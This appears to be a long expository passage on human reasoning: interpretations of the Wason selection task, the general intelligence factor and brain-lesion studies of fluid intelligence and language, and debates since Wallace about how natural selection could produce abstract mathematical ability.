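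Part of this result may have a more ordinary explanation. A dishonest mother would break the rule to get her child into the better school, but a careless volunteer might just as easily send a Grover City child to the worse one. Someone trying to catch both errors would turn over extra cards, and the experimenters counted every answer except the exact pair as wrong. This could also explain why people notice accidental breaches of safety rules as readily as deliberate ones. Forgetting a gas mask is dangerous, but wearing one needlessly does no harm, so people have only one kind of mistake to look for.

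### Are the two versions the same problem?

Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, argues that the drinking rule and the letter rule differ in more than subject matter, contrary to what the usual argument for cheater detection assumes. People given the letter rule have to find out whether it is true, whereas people given the drinking rule have to find out who is disobeying it. The drinking rule is a requirement, and it remains in force however many teenagers are drinking beer. On Fodor's analysis, the law applies to beer drinkers and what it requires of them is being over 19. It is therefore natural to check the 16-year-old, who certainly fails to meet that requirement. People might do better on the drinking version because it is an easier logical problem, which they could solve without a special module.

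Fodor is right that comparing these two versions proves little. But his objection cannot explain the differences within the table above, where success ranges from 32% to 80% even though every rule is a requirement.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) raise a more damaging objection in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*. They suggest that most people who attempt the puzzle hardly reason about the cards. People interpret the rule as they would any remark in conversation, drawing the consequences that come easily until they see enough of a point to it, and then pick the cards that would test those consequences. From "If there is an A, there is a 7", they readily infer that this particular A has a 7 behind it, and so choose the A alone. They may also infer that there are cards with an A and a 7, and so choose the A and the 7. They will choose the A and the 8 only if they understand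 the rule as denying that there are As without 7s.

People sometimes use conditionals as denials. If Peter proposes buying some cheap champagne and Mary replies, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive," she means that there is no such thing as cheap champagne. Sperber and colleagues inferred that the four-card task can be made easy on any subject if the experimenter makes the counterexample easy to think of, gives people a reason to care whether it exists, and has someone state the rule at a natural point in a story.

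They tested the recipe on four statements of fact. In the first, the leader of a sect denies a rumour that he has had virgins artificially inseminated, and insists that if a woman in the sect has a child, she has had sex. Of 27 computer science students in Paris, 78% chose the right cards, but only 26% of the same students solved a version with letters and numbers. In the second, a clerk who doubts that bachelors like children bets that if a volunteer for a childcare scheme is male, he is married. Here 65% chose correctly, compared with 16% of another group who read a bet that male volunteers would be dark-haired. In the third, a prince claims that everyone of working age in his country has a job. The success rate was 70%, compared with 25% when he said that nobody over 65 has a job.

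The fourth experiment used only numbers and letters. In the story, a machine was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front, but it had sometimes printed an A instead. A man repaired it and announced that if a card had a 6 on the front, it now had an E on the back. Of the 21 people who read this story, 57% chose correctly. In another version, the man only thought he had noticed a pattern in the cards, and the story did not say what else might be on the back of a 6. Only 5% chose correctly. Two further versions each changed just one of these two features, and 38% chose correctly in each.

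The machine problem is especially hard to explain by cheater detection, because nobody in it takes a benefit, breaks a promise or faces a hazard. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that when a rule describes an exchange, the specialised mechanism takes over before general comprehension can settle the answer. This would rescue their account, but they thereby concede that a high success rate alone does not show that a specialised mechanism is at work. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) reject the reply and conclude that psychologists have "grossly overestimated" the puzzle's value for studying inference. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) report an experiment that supports this conclusion. They could use the same rule to lead people to the right or the wrong cards, whether they presented it as a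 fact or as an obligation.

None of this shows that the mind has a general reasoner. Sperber himself defends massive modularity, and his 1995 paper leaves open the possibility that the processes that interpret speech are specialised too.

### When the "wrong" card is worth turning

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) question whether the usual answer is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people who test a rule normally want to learn about the world at large, and the cases that could refute the rule are not always the most informative.

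In Oaksford and Chater's example, the hypothesis is that eating tripe always makes people sick. The alternative is that it makes no difference, and both initially seem equally likely. Suppose a tenth of people eat tripe, and a tenth of those who don't eat it feel sick anyway. Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty as −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H), summed over the hypotheses H, which is 1 bit here. The value of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce this uncertainty on average.

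The chance that a tripe eater feels sick is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If they feel well, the hypothesis is false and no uncertainty remains. If they feel sick, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, and 0.44 bits of uncertainty remain. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits, so asking a tripe eater how they feel reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.76 bits. The same calculation for the other three people gives the values below. The last column shows how often people chose the corresponding card in 34 abstract versions of Wason's task, which Oaksford and Chater pooled from earlier studies with 845 participants.

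| Person to question | Card | Expected information | People choosing the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe | P | 0.76 bits | 89% |
| Feels sick | Q | 0.16 bits | 62% |
| Feels well | not-Q | 0.05 bits | 25% |
| Did not eat tripe | not-P | 0 bits | 16% |

The two orders match. Questioning someone who feels well is usually a waste of time, because most people feel well and few of them have eaten tripe. The match depends on both P and Q being rare. If half the population ate tripe, questioning a well person would be worth 0.31 bits and questioning a sick one only 0.16. Oaksford and Chater argue that rarity is the normal case, since most properties that people make rules about apply to few things.

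This gives a plausible reason why people find the 7 attractive, but it does not make the 7 a correct answer. The instructions ask about four particular cards, and turning over the 7 cannot reveal whether any of them breaks the rule. At most, people are applying a sensible habit to a question it does not suit. Sperber and colleagues also found evidence against the account. Male volunteers should seem rarer in the bachelors story than in the dark-hair story, which should make the not-Q card less attractive, but 76% chose it in the bachelors story, compared with 31% in the dark-hair story. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, answered that relevance itself needs explaining and that information gain explains it.

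### Pooled results and later tests

In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird published a meta-analysis of 228 experiments with the task, summarised in Khemlani's *50 years of the selection task* (2018). They argue that intuition leads people to select examples of the rule, while deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples. An earlier version, *The Wason Selection Task* (2017), compared each experiment with 10,000 simulated ones in which people chose every card independently. Real choices were more patterned than the simulated ones, because people tend to choose cards in combinations. This counts against the many theories that treat each card as a separate decision. Ragni and Johnson-Laird say that only one of 15 later rivals to their own theory survived the analysis.

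David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer dispute this. In an abstract reprinted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), they say that several of the tests distinguish between theories less well than Ragni's group supposed, and that the winning model often fails to fit the data. After half a century, psychologists agree on the basic pattern of choices but not on what produces it.

*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013) reproduced the advantage for bargains and tested whether it depends on general mental capacity. People with less capacity and people doing a second task at the same time did as well as others on the bargain version, but worse than others on a version without a bargain. An automatic cheater-detection module would produce this pattern. The result also fits relevance theory, because interpreting a remark in conversation is quick and effortless too.

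### Learning the abstract version

Content effects show that people do not ordinarily solve such problems with logic that ignores subject matter. The reversed bargains, R.M.'s errors and the Grover High results also give some support to a mechanism for detecting cheats, and no rival explains all three without extra assumptions. But the large jump in success that made the theory famous is not distinctive evidence for it, since a story about a faulty printing machine can produce a similar jump. Even a well-confirmed module for social exchange would not explain how people reason about everything else.

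A minority of people solve the original puzzle, and they are evidence about that wider question. Stone and colleagues note that success rates stay low among people who have been taught logic or offered rewards. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, which compares AI systems with people, describes the task as challenging even for those with substantial education in logic. But success can carry over from one version of the puzzle to another. In the sect experiment, students who began with the story about virgin mothers did better on the letters and numbers than students who took the two tasks in the opposite order.

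Someone who understands why the 8 matters can look for cases of P without Q in a rule about anything. A mechanism that responds only to bargains or hazards could not do this, because the letter rule contains neither. So at least some human reasoning must use a procedure that does not depend on subject matter. Cosmides and colleagues accept a few domain-general tools alongside the specialised ones. In the library model, where one processor draws on many bodies of knowledge, the procedure would be one more piece of knowledge. But it does not seem to come naturally, since most university students miss the 8, while children of three or four can already spot someone breaking a bargain.

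## Does the brain have a general-purpose reasoning system?

Someone who solves Wason's puzzle with letters and numbers is reasoning about a rule without any help from what the rule is about. The brain may have a system for this kind of reasoning that people can apply to almost any problem. Psychologists have looked for signs of such a system in scores on mental tests, and neuroscientists in brain scans and in patients with brain damage.

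### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern almost everywhere. People who score above average on a test of vocabulary, memory, arithmetic or visual puzzles tend to score above average on the others. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, g.

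Suppose many people take four tests, each with a variance of 1, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The total variance is 4. The best one-number summary weights the tests equally, adding the four scores and dividing by 2 so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The sum has a variance of 4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, with 1 from each test and 0.5 from each of the 12 ordered pairs. Halving the sum divides its variance by 4, which leaves 2.5. This first factor therefore accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the total variance. *Cognition Disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in real sets of tests, g accounts for nearly half of the differences between healthy people.

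But g describes how people differ, not how each person's mind works. A general reasoner that worked equally well in everyone would produce no correlations. Correlations can also appear without a general reasoner, and psychologists have proposed at least two ways this could happen.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that separate abilities help each other grow, which they called mutualism. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. In a simplified version of their model, each of four abilities ends up at its own limit plus 16% of the level of each other ability. If someone's limit for memory is 10 points above average and their other limits are average, they end up about 11 points above average in memory and nearly 3 points above average in the other three abilities. Across a population in which the limits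 are uncorrelated, each pair of abilities still correlates at about 0.5, and the first factor again accounts for about 62.5% of the variance.

In 2016, Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a different explanation, process overlap theory, in which every test draws on several mental processes and any two tests have some of them in common. For example, four tests might draw on a pool of four processes, with each test using a different three of them plus one process of its own. Any two tests then share two of their four processes. If the processes vary independently and count equally, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, even though no single process contributes to all four tests. Kovacs and Conway think that the shared processes are mainly those that hold information in mind and control attention. They therefore accept that some mechanisms are domain-general, but regard g as an index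 that summarises several of them.

Egeland counted positive correlations as evidence for a general ability, but they fit either of these theories as well as they fit a single general reasoning system.

### The multiple-demand network

In 2000 John Duncan and Adrian Owen compared brain-imaging studies of very different tasks and found that the same patches of the frontal lobes were repeatedly active. Neuroscientists now group these patches with regions of the parietal lobes, further back in the brain, as the multiple-demand network. Tests of working memory, switching attention and holding back a habitual response all activate it. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes a recent map based on scans of 449 people doing three kinds of demanding task. Activity for all three overlapped most strongly in ten regions on each side of the brain. These regions are far apart,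 but their activity rises and falls together even when people are resting.

Duncan's explanation is that any complex task has to be split into steps, and the network selects and assembles what each step needs. In one kind of puzzle, a row of figures changes in shape, shading and size, and the task is to draw the next one. Someone might work out the shape, keep it in mind, turn to the shading and then combine the results. Each step is easy, but people can lose track of which one they are on. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that the errors associated with low fluid intelligence become more common as a task gains rules. Extra rules can cause errors even when people know that those rules don't currently apply. We would expect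 this if the difficulty lies in focusing on the right part of the task.

Monkeys may have a simpler version of the network. For *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (2026), researchers scanned people and two macaques as they worked through a maze with their eyes, one move at a time. The human scans closely matched the known network. The macaques had similar activity in several places, but only one active patch on the side of the frontal lobe, where humans have more than one.

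### What brain damage does to reasoning

A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Studying patients with brain damage is a better test of necessity, because people who lose a necessary region should do worse at the task.

In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with long-standing injuries to limited parts of the brain. They wanted to distinguish the multiple-demand network from the language network, areas mostly on the left side that respond to words and sentences. The two networks lie side by side in the frontal lobe, and their exact positions vary from person to person, so earlier studies of frontal damage could have confused them.

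Woolgar and colleagues mapped the multiple-demand network using scans of 63 healthy people remembering four or eight locations on a grid, and the language network using scans of 220 people reading sentences and lists of made-up words. The maps gave the proportion of healthy people in whom each point of the brain responded, and the researchers weighted each patient's damage by these proportions. For example, two cubic centimetres of damage in a place that responded in half of the healthy people would count as one. They then compared each patient's scores on two puzzle tests with the scores expected from the patient's age and estimated IQ before the injury.

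Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), but damage to the language network did not predict this loss (r = 0.04). Patients also had a minute to produce as many words as they could beginning with a given letter. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted worse scores on this task (r = −0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not (r = 0.17). The overall size of the injuries cannot explain both results.

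However, the effect on fluid intelligence is modest. With a correlation of −0.30, damage to the network accounted for only about 9% of the variation in loss. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, so their study could not show what happens to reasoning when language is severely impaired.

A larger study reached a different conclusion. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Each problem shows a grid of geometric figures with one missing. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worst. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, the 153 with damage to the multiple-demand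 network scored about the same as the 23 without such damage, after adjusting for age and earlier IQ. Scores were also unrelated to how much of an injury fell inside the network.

*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to other kinds of reasoning. One test asked which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same abstract rule as a third set. Another included questions with no definite answer, such as whether Helen gets better grades than Dorothy when all we know is that Chris gets better grades than both. The table shows average scores from both studies.

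| Location of damage | Raven's matrices (out of 12) | Analogies | Questions with no definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (healthy people) | 8.7 | 79% | 76% |
| Left frontal | 7.7 | 73% | 66% |
| Right frontal | 6.5 | 63% | 48% |
| Left, outside the frontal lobe | 8.0 | 79% | 69% |
| Right, outside the frontal lobe | 8.1 | 76% | 72% |

Mole and colleagues also gave Raven's matrices to 181 patients, but 116 of them had already taken part in the earlier study, so their study is only partly an independent confirmation. Among the 65 new patients, the 14 with right frontal damage averaged 5.6 and the 10 with left frontal damage averaged 7.3.

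These results are weaker evidence against the multiple-demand account than they first appear. The comparison group of 23 was small, and Cipolotti and colleagues measured the share of each injury that lay inside the network. A tiny injury wholly inside the network would therefore rank higher on this measure than a large one that destroyed much more of it. Damage to one part of the network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict lower test scores, and the researchers say their findings do not rule the network out.

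The evidence about the parietal lobes is a more serious problem for Duncan's view. An earlier analysis of Woolgar's patients found a strong correlation between damage to the network and loss of fluid intelligence among the few with parietal injuries (r = −0.65). In Cipolotti's larger parietal group, the correlation was close to zero (r = −0.06). The parietal regions may be active during reasoning without being essential to it.

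The brain could still have a general-purpose reasoning system even if only the right frontal lobe proves essential. The patients with right frontal damage had trouble with figures, colours and statements about people, and damage to a mechanism that handles only one kind of material would not explain all of these problems.

Sozer and colleagues linked g to a different location from the other studies. They analysed 23 tests taken by 473 patients, and associated low g with damage where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and with damage to the fibres that connect regions of the left hemisphere. This need not contradict the other studies, because the 23 tests covered language and memory as well as reasoning. An injury that makes it hard to understand words, or that disconnects many regions, could lower a wide range of scores without damaging a general reasoning system.

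Some practical problems seem to depend on much more than fluid intelligence. In Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, 32 patients had nine minutes to divide evenly among three office jobs at an imaginary hotel, such as sorting bills and putting name tags in alphabetical order. Many did this badly, and neither their fluid intelligence nor the damage to their multiple-demand network explained their poor performance. Patients who did badly on the hotel task also did not consistently do badly on two other new tests. Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks involve so many different abilities that almost any injury can disrupt them.

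### Reasoning without language

Language is another candidate for a general-purpose system, because people can put almost any subject into words. Some philosophers and linguists have argued that people think in words, or at least need them for complex thought. If so, severe aphasia should destroy the ability to reason.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) collects evidence that reasoning does not depend on language. Some people who have lost most of their vocabulary and grammar can still do mathematics, work out causes and effects, find their way around and understand what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the language network responds strongly to sentences, but hardly at all when they do sums, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's thoughts. Conversely, people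 with Down or Williams syndrome can have nearly typical language despite an intellectual disability.

Until recently, there was less evidence about formal logic, which looks more like language than most other kinds of thought do. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned healthy adults during three tasks. In the first, participants had to discover a rule that changed lists of numbers, such as one that turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 into 8, 6, 8. In the second, they judged arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." In the third, they looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns.

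Reading sentences instead of nonsense words raised activity in the language network by an estimated 1.55%, while discovering a rule instead of applying a known one raised it by only 0.26%. The network responded to the arguments, which people had to read, but harder arguments produced no more activity than easier ones of similar length. The increase for harder patterns was too small to distinguish from chance.

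Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Neither could reliably say who splashed whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. discovered 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. discovered 39 of 40, in line with healthy people their age. On a test of geometric patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages. Only two patients were tested, but even one who reasons this well with such impaired grammar is evidence that reasoning doesn't require grammar.

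Other patients with aphasia do reason poorly, as the title of *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) indicates. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage both the language network and nearby brain areas. A patient who loses language but can still reason is therefore more informative than one who loses both abilities.

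Drijvers, Small and Skipper think that language is spread widely across the brain, not confined to a compact network, and that researchers miss much of it by subtracting one scan from another and averaging the results. If they are right, a lack of activity in the usual language areas is weaker evidence that people are reasoning without language. Their objection weakens the evidence from S.A. and G.S. less, because those patients could not understand a simple sentence with whatever language they had left.

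Supposedly non-verbal tests may involve language too. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) gives the example of putting pictures in order, which requires understanding or making up a story. Experimenters have also found that people can have more trouble solving a non-verbal problem while doing a verbal task, such as repeating syllables. But repeating syllables mainly occupies areas that control speech, and any second task might distract people. Kean and colleagues argue that a convincing experiment would compare the verbal task with an equally hard non-verbal one.

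Adults with aphasia had decades of language before their injuries, so evidence from them cannot settle whether people need language to learn to reason. *Brain function in language and associated networks* (2026) points to autistic children who speak few words or none. Some have a normal non-verbal IQ, but their understanding of meaning never reaches normal levels. Autism affects much more than language, however, so deaf children whose parents can hear may be a better test. Some go years with almost no language because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations, although some of these abilities develop late.

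Language can thus help reasoning develop, and it supplies much of what people reason about. But in adults, at least, the ability to reason about many subjects does not depend on an intact language network.

### General systems among specialised ones

In the scans by Kean and colleagues, discovering number rules and solving pattern puzzles strongly activated the multiple-demand network, but the harder logical arguments activated other frontal and parietal areas instead. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) describes a frontal network that responds during both deduction and the discovery of rules. It is distinct from the multiple-demand network, the language network, and the networks that people use to think about physical objects and other minds. General reasoning may therefore depend on at least two systems, which fits process overlap theory better than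 it fits a single source of g.

Whether such a system counts as a module depends on the definition. Its function is specialised, since it handles abstract relations and not faces or grammar. But half of the arguments in the experiment used nonsense words, as in "If the tep is ag", so the system cannot be limited to one subject. It could still be domain-specific under Barrett and Kurzban's definition of a domain, but under the ordinary definition both it and the multiple-demand network are domain-general. Massive modularity is consistent with these findings if a module is any mechanism with its own function, but not if every module must have its own subject matter.

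General systems do not make specialised ones unnecessary. R.M. had trouble spotting cheats despite his normal IQ. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the library model, which has a single processor. The separate networks for physical and social reasoning are also hard to explain with that version, although they could be specialised stores of knowledge.

Duncan's account also suggests how general and specialised systems might work together. A network that selects what each step of a task requires could do part of the routing that Fodor thought a mind made up of modules would need. It would still do much less than his central system, because keeping the steps of a task in order does not explain how people think of the relevant fact.

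## How could natural selection produce minds able to do mathematics?

People can discover rules about numbers and judge arguments about things that do not exist. Natural selection shaped the brain systems they use for this, but not because their ancestors needed algebra. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to think the theory could not explain such abilities.

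### Wallace's problem

Wallace first raised the problem in April 1869, in a few sentences at the end of a review of geology books. He developed it in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He argued that natural selection preserves a trait only if it is useful at the time. It can make creatures slightly better than their competitors, but it cannot prepare them for a future way of life. If people had an elaborate organ long before they had any use for it, he concluded, something other than natural selection must have produced it.

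Wallace thought the human brain was such an organ. He shared the racial assumptions of his time, and wrote of foragers and other small-scale peoples as "savages" whose thinking was little better than an animal's. He believed brain volume was a good measure of intellect, and estimated that the average volumes for apes, "savages" and Europeans were in the ratio 10 : 26 : 32. Some tribes reportedly counted only to three or five, and he guessed that a good mathematician surpassed their members by more than a thousand to one. Yet their brains were about five-sixths as large as a European's. He inferred that these people had "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor".

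He thought natural selection could explain some refined faculties, such as justice and kindness within a tribe, which would help it defeat its rivals. But he could see no use in early human life for the idea of infinity, or for the abstract notions of form and number that make geometry and arithmetic possible. He concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution, much as farmers guided the evolution of the Guernsey cow. He added that the difficulties would remain even if this explanation was wrong.

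Wallace's evidence was poor, because brain volume is a crude guide to intellect and he badly underestimated how much foragers have to think. But the puzzle does not depend on either mistake. Children from any society can learn mathematics at school, so the capacity to learn it must be much older than schools.

Darwin was worried before he read Wallace's review, and wrote to him on 27 March 1869, "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own & my child." After reading it, he replied on 14 April, "I differ grievously from you", and said that he saw no need for an additional cause in the case of humans. He answered publicly in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he listed what people had invented without civilisation: weapons, traps, canoes, and fire, which makes tough roots digestible and poisonous ones harmless. He attributed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination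 and reason, so he could not understand why Wallace thought selection would have stopped at a brain slightly better than an ape's. This is a good answer about the brain in general, but it doesn't explain why a brain that is good at making traps should also be capable of geometry.

### Useful, incidental or assembled

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that foragers did need their brains. In *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871) he quoted Wallace's own description of hunters who know every hill and stream for perhaps a hundred miles around and find their way by the moss on trees and the evening flight of birds. Huxley thought even skill with numbers would have been useful, because someone who counts a little better than the neighbours gets the most yams when they barter and better estimates the size of an enemy tribe.

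Natural selection could plausibly have favoured the ability to count directly, but this explanation does not extend to higher mathematics. Huxley supposed that abstract ideas of form and number appear only in fairly advanced societies, where selection then favours people who are good at them. If that were the whole explanation, people whose recent ancestors were foragers would be unable to learn geometry, but they can learn it.

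The American philosopher Chauncey Wright suggested in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870) that whatever foragers could do beyond their needs was "only incidental" to abilities they did need. Similarly, many animals feed by suction, the principle engineers use in pumps, without having a faculty prepared in advance for engineering. Wright's main candidate for the useful ability was language. To use a word, a person has to attend to both the sign and the thing it brings to mind, and Wright suspected that even the simplest language takes more brain power than anything an animal does. Abstract reasoning might then be only a short step further.

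Any ability could be called a by-product, so the claim is more informative when it specifies which useful parts make up the ability and how they fit together. Wright partly did this when he proposed that many supposedly separate faculties are "simple combinations or easy extensions" of others. Such an account can also be tested, because it implies that people will find some abstract subjects harder than others, depending on how well the old parts suit each subject.

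In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker combines all three answers. He proposes that foraging did select for powerful reasoning, but only about matters such as objects, places, living things and other people. Metaphor then lets people apply this reasoning to subjects their ancestors never thought about.

### Outwitting plants and animals

Tooby and DeVore (1987) introduced the term "cognitive niche" in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*. As Pinker explains their idea, it starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, except fruit, is part of another organism that is harmed by losing it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour or stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve better weapons or livers that are better at breaking down poisons. Each side takes many generations to adapt to the other.

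Humans can overcome other species' defenses much faster than those defenses evolve. A plant species may need thousands of years to evolve a new poison, but a person can work out within a lifetime that soaking or cooking removes it. The species can then regain its protection only by evolving again. People do this with mental models of cause and effect, which let them devise traps and ways of preparing food that suit wherever they live.

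Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows several feet underground. A cloud of insects at the entrance shows that a burrow is occupied. The hunters light crusts from old termite nests, which give off thick smoke, and fan the smoke into the burrow. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other exits, which they seal. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement.

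Once, they dug several holes and found nothing. One man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot and marked the spot. He then broke off the vine at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. They dug where the noise had been and found the armadillo at once. The method requires some practical geometry, since a length of vine above ground stands for a distance below it.

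The hunt also needed several people who could talk to each other. Pinker argues that know-how, cooperation and language each made the others more valuable. Someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the skill, unlike a fish they give away. Knowledge is therefore ideal for exchanging favours, because the giver loses little and the receiver gains something valuable. Grammar lets people share far more knowledge. With about ten choices of word at each point, a speaker can form 10^20 different twenty-word sentences, enough to describe almost any new trick or bargain.

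### Tracking and improvised solutions

Huxley thought that a hunter following game used reasoning accurate enough to "assure some reputation to a man of science". Suppose a hunter finds the prints of an antelope. It rained just before dawn, but raindrops have not pitted the prints, so the animal passed after the rain. One foot has left a fainter mark than the others at every step, so the animal is probably lame and cannot have gone far. It is now noon and very hot. Antelopes usually rest in the shade at such times, and the trail points towards a clump of trees. The hunter stops following each print and goes straight to the trees, keeping downwind. If he finds no fresh prints there, he has to revise his theory.

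The hunter's ancestors could not have inherited a rule about this antelope or this morning's rain. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Cosmides and Tooby call the ability to solve new problems by using such facts "improvisational intelligence". They contrast it with "dedicated intelligence", the ability of a specialised mechanism to solve the kind of problem it evolved for. A spider shows dedicated intelligence when it builds a web, even an intricate one.

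Improvisation seems to conflict with their case for modules, because selection can build a specialised mechanism only around patterns that persist for many generations. Most facts the hunter uses hold only for a few hours or in one place. After last night's rain, unmarked prints are a sign of freshness this morning, but they won't be tomorrow if tonight is dry. Even this morning, a print under a dense tree may be several days old and still unmarked, because the tree kept the rain off. A mind that stored the rule "unmarked prints are fresh" would soon be misled.

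Cosmides and Tooby suggest that the mind tracks the conditions under which each piece of information holds, which they call its scope. A fact may be true only here, only today, only according to somebody else, or only if a certain guess is right. The mind can then use the fact within those limits without treating it as true everywhere. This lets specialised systems exchange information that would otherwise corrupt them. In the hunt, one system might supply expectations about how animals behave and another might work out how shade moves with the sun, while both use the fact that it rained before dawn. On this account, improvisational intelligence comes from many modules working together, with extra machinery to control what passes between them.

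This is a more serious attempt to explain flexible thinking than the suggestion that chess happens to trigger a module for outwitting rivals. But it relies on a system that is domain-general under the ordinary definition, because a system that records where facts hold has to do so for facts about weather, animals, promises and lies. The system also can't by itself determine which facts the hunter considers, since he has to think of the rain before he can ask where it fell.

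The same ability would be useful in mathematics, where people often reason from assumptions they don't believe. To prove that there is no largest prime number, someone can suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of those primes, so it must have a prime factor that is not among them, which contradicts the assumption. This works only if the person can draw conclusions from the assumption without coming to believe it.

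### Borrowing from space and force

Scope may explain how people reason about suppositions, but not where they get ideas like "variable" or "function". Pinker begins by observing that people are not naturally good at abstract subjects. In most times and places, their only number words have been "one", "two" and "many", though they have also had a rough sense of larger amounts. Their untaught ideas about physics resemble the medieval theory that a moving object carries a force inside it that gradually runs out. Natural selection therefore only had to produce whatever allows people to learn mathematics with effort, not a talent for it.

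Pinker finds a clue in ordinary language, where people use the vocabulary of space and force for ownership, change, time and influence. They say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance goes to Fred, a light goes from green to red and a meeting goes from 3:00 to 4:00, though only the messenger travels. Similarly, Rose can force a door to open, force Sadie to leave or force herself to leave.

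Children produce some expressions of this kind that they can't have heard from adults, which suggests that the expressions aren't just dead metaphors people repeat without thinking about space. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using "behind" to mean "after". Experiments have also found that a simple spatial task interferes with thinking about time and possession. One event often reminds people of another that shares only its abstract structure. A man whose barber won't cut his hair short enough may think of his wife, who won't cook his steak for long enough. Pinker suggests that the mind finds new uses for its old concepts through this kind of reminding.

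These concepts are useful because of the inferences that come with them. If an object moves from one place to another, it is now in the second place and wasn't before. Likewise, if Michael gives Lisa a book, she now owns it and didn't before. If a push moved a stone, the stone would have stayed put without the push. Similarly, if Michael made Lisa be polite, she would not have been polite otherwise. A variable takes different values much as an object occupies different places, and a cause changes a variable's value much as a push moves an object. Pinker thinks a mind with these two ideas, and the ability to combine them into larger structures, could do science.

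Sperber's distinction between proper and actual domains can explain how an old mechanism comes to respond to new things, as when people feel disgust at fudge shaped like feces. Metaphor extends the idea much further, because the new subject needs to share only the logical structure of the old one, not its look, sound or smell.

### Is this a just-so story?

Critics of evolutionary psychology often complain of "just-so stories", plausible but uncheckable accounts of how a trait originated. The cognitive niche is open to this complaint because it seems to explain too much. If reasoning is a good way to get food, other animals should have evolved it as well. But *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, an essay in the Rutherford Journal, points out that almost all species have done well without high intelligence and that evolution shows no general trend towards it.

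Pinker replies that large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so they evolve only where the benefits are unusually high. Human ancestors had hands that could make and carry things, ate meat, which takes more intelligence to obtain than leaves, and lived in groups where skills could spread. Across animal species, greater intelligence tends to go with meat-eating, larger groups and longer childhoods. But only one species has entered the cognitive niche, and Pinker admits that this rules out a statistical test of why it was ours.

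The fossil record fits his account, since upright walking and grasping hands came before the great expansion of the brain. Large animals also seem to have gone extinct after people arrived in new regions, which fits the account too, though a changing climate may have contributed to some of these extinctions. Data on living foragers are more informative. Men in these societies eat more calories than they produce until they are about 18. Their output peaks at 32 and holds steady until 45. If hunting depended mainly on strength and speed, output should peak earlier, so the late peak suggests that hunting takes many years to learn. We can't tell from these data how much hunters work out for themselves, and some anthropologists think that foragers depend far more on inherited know-how than on their own reasoning.

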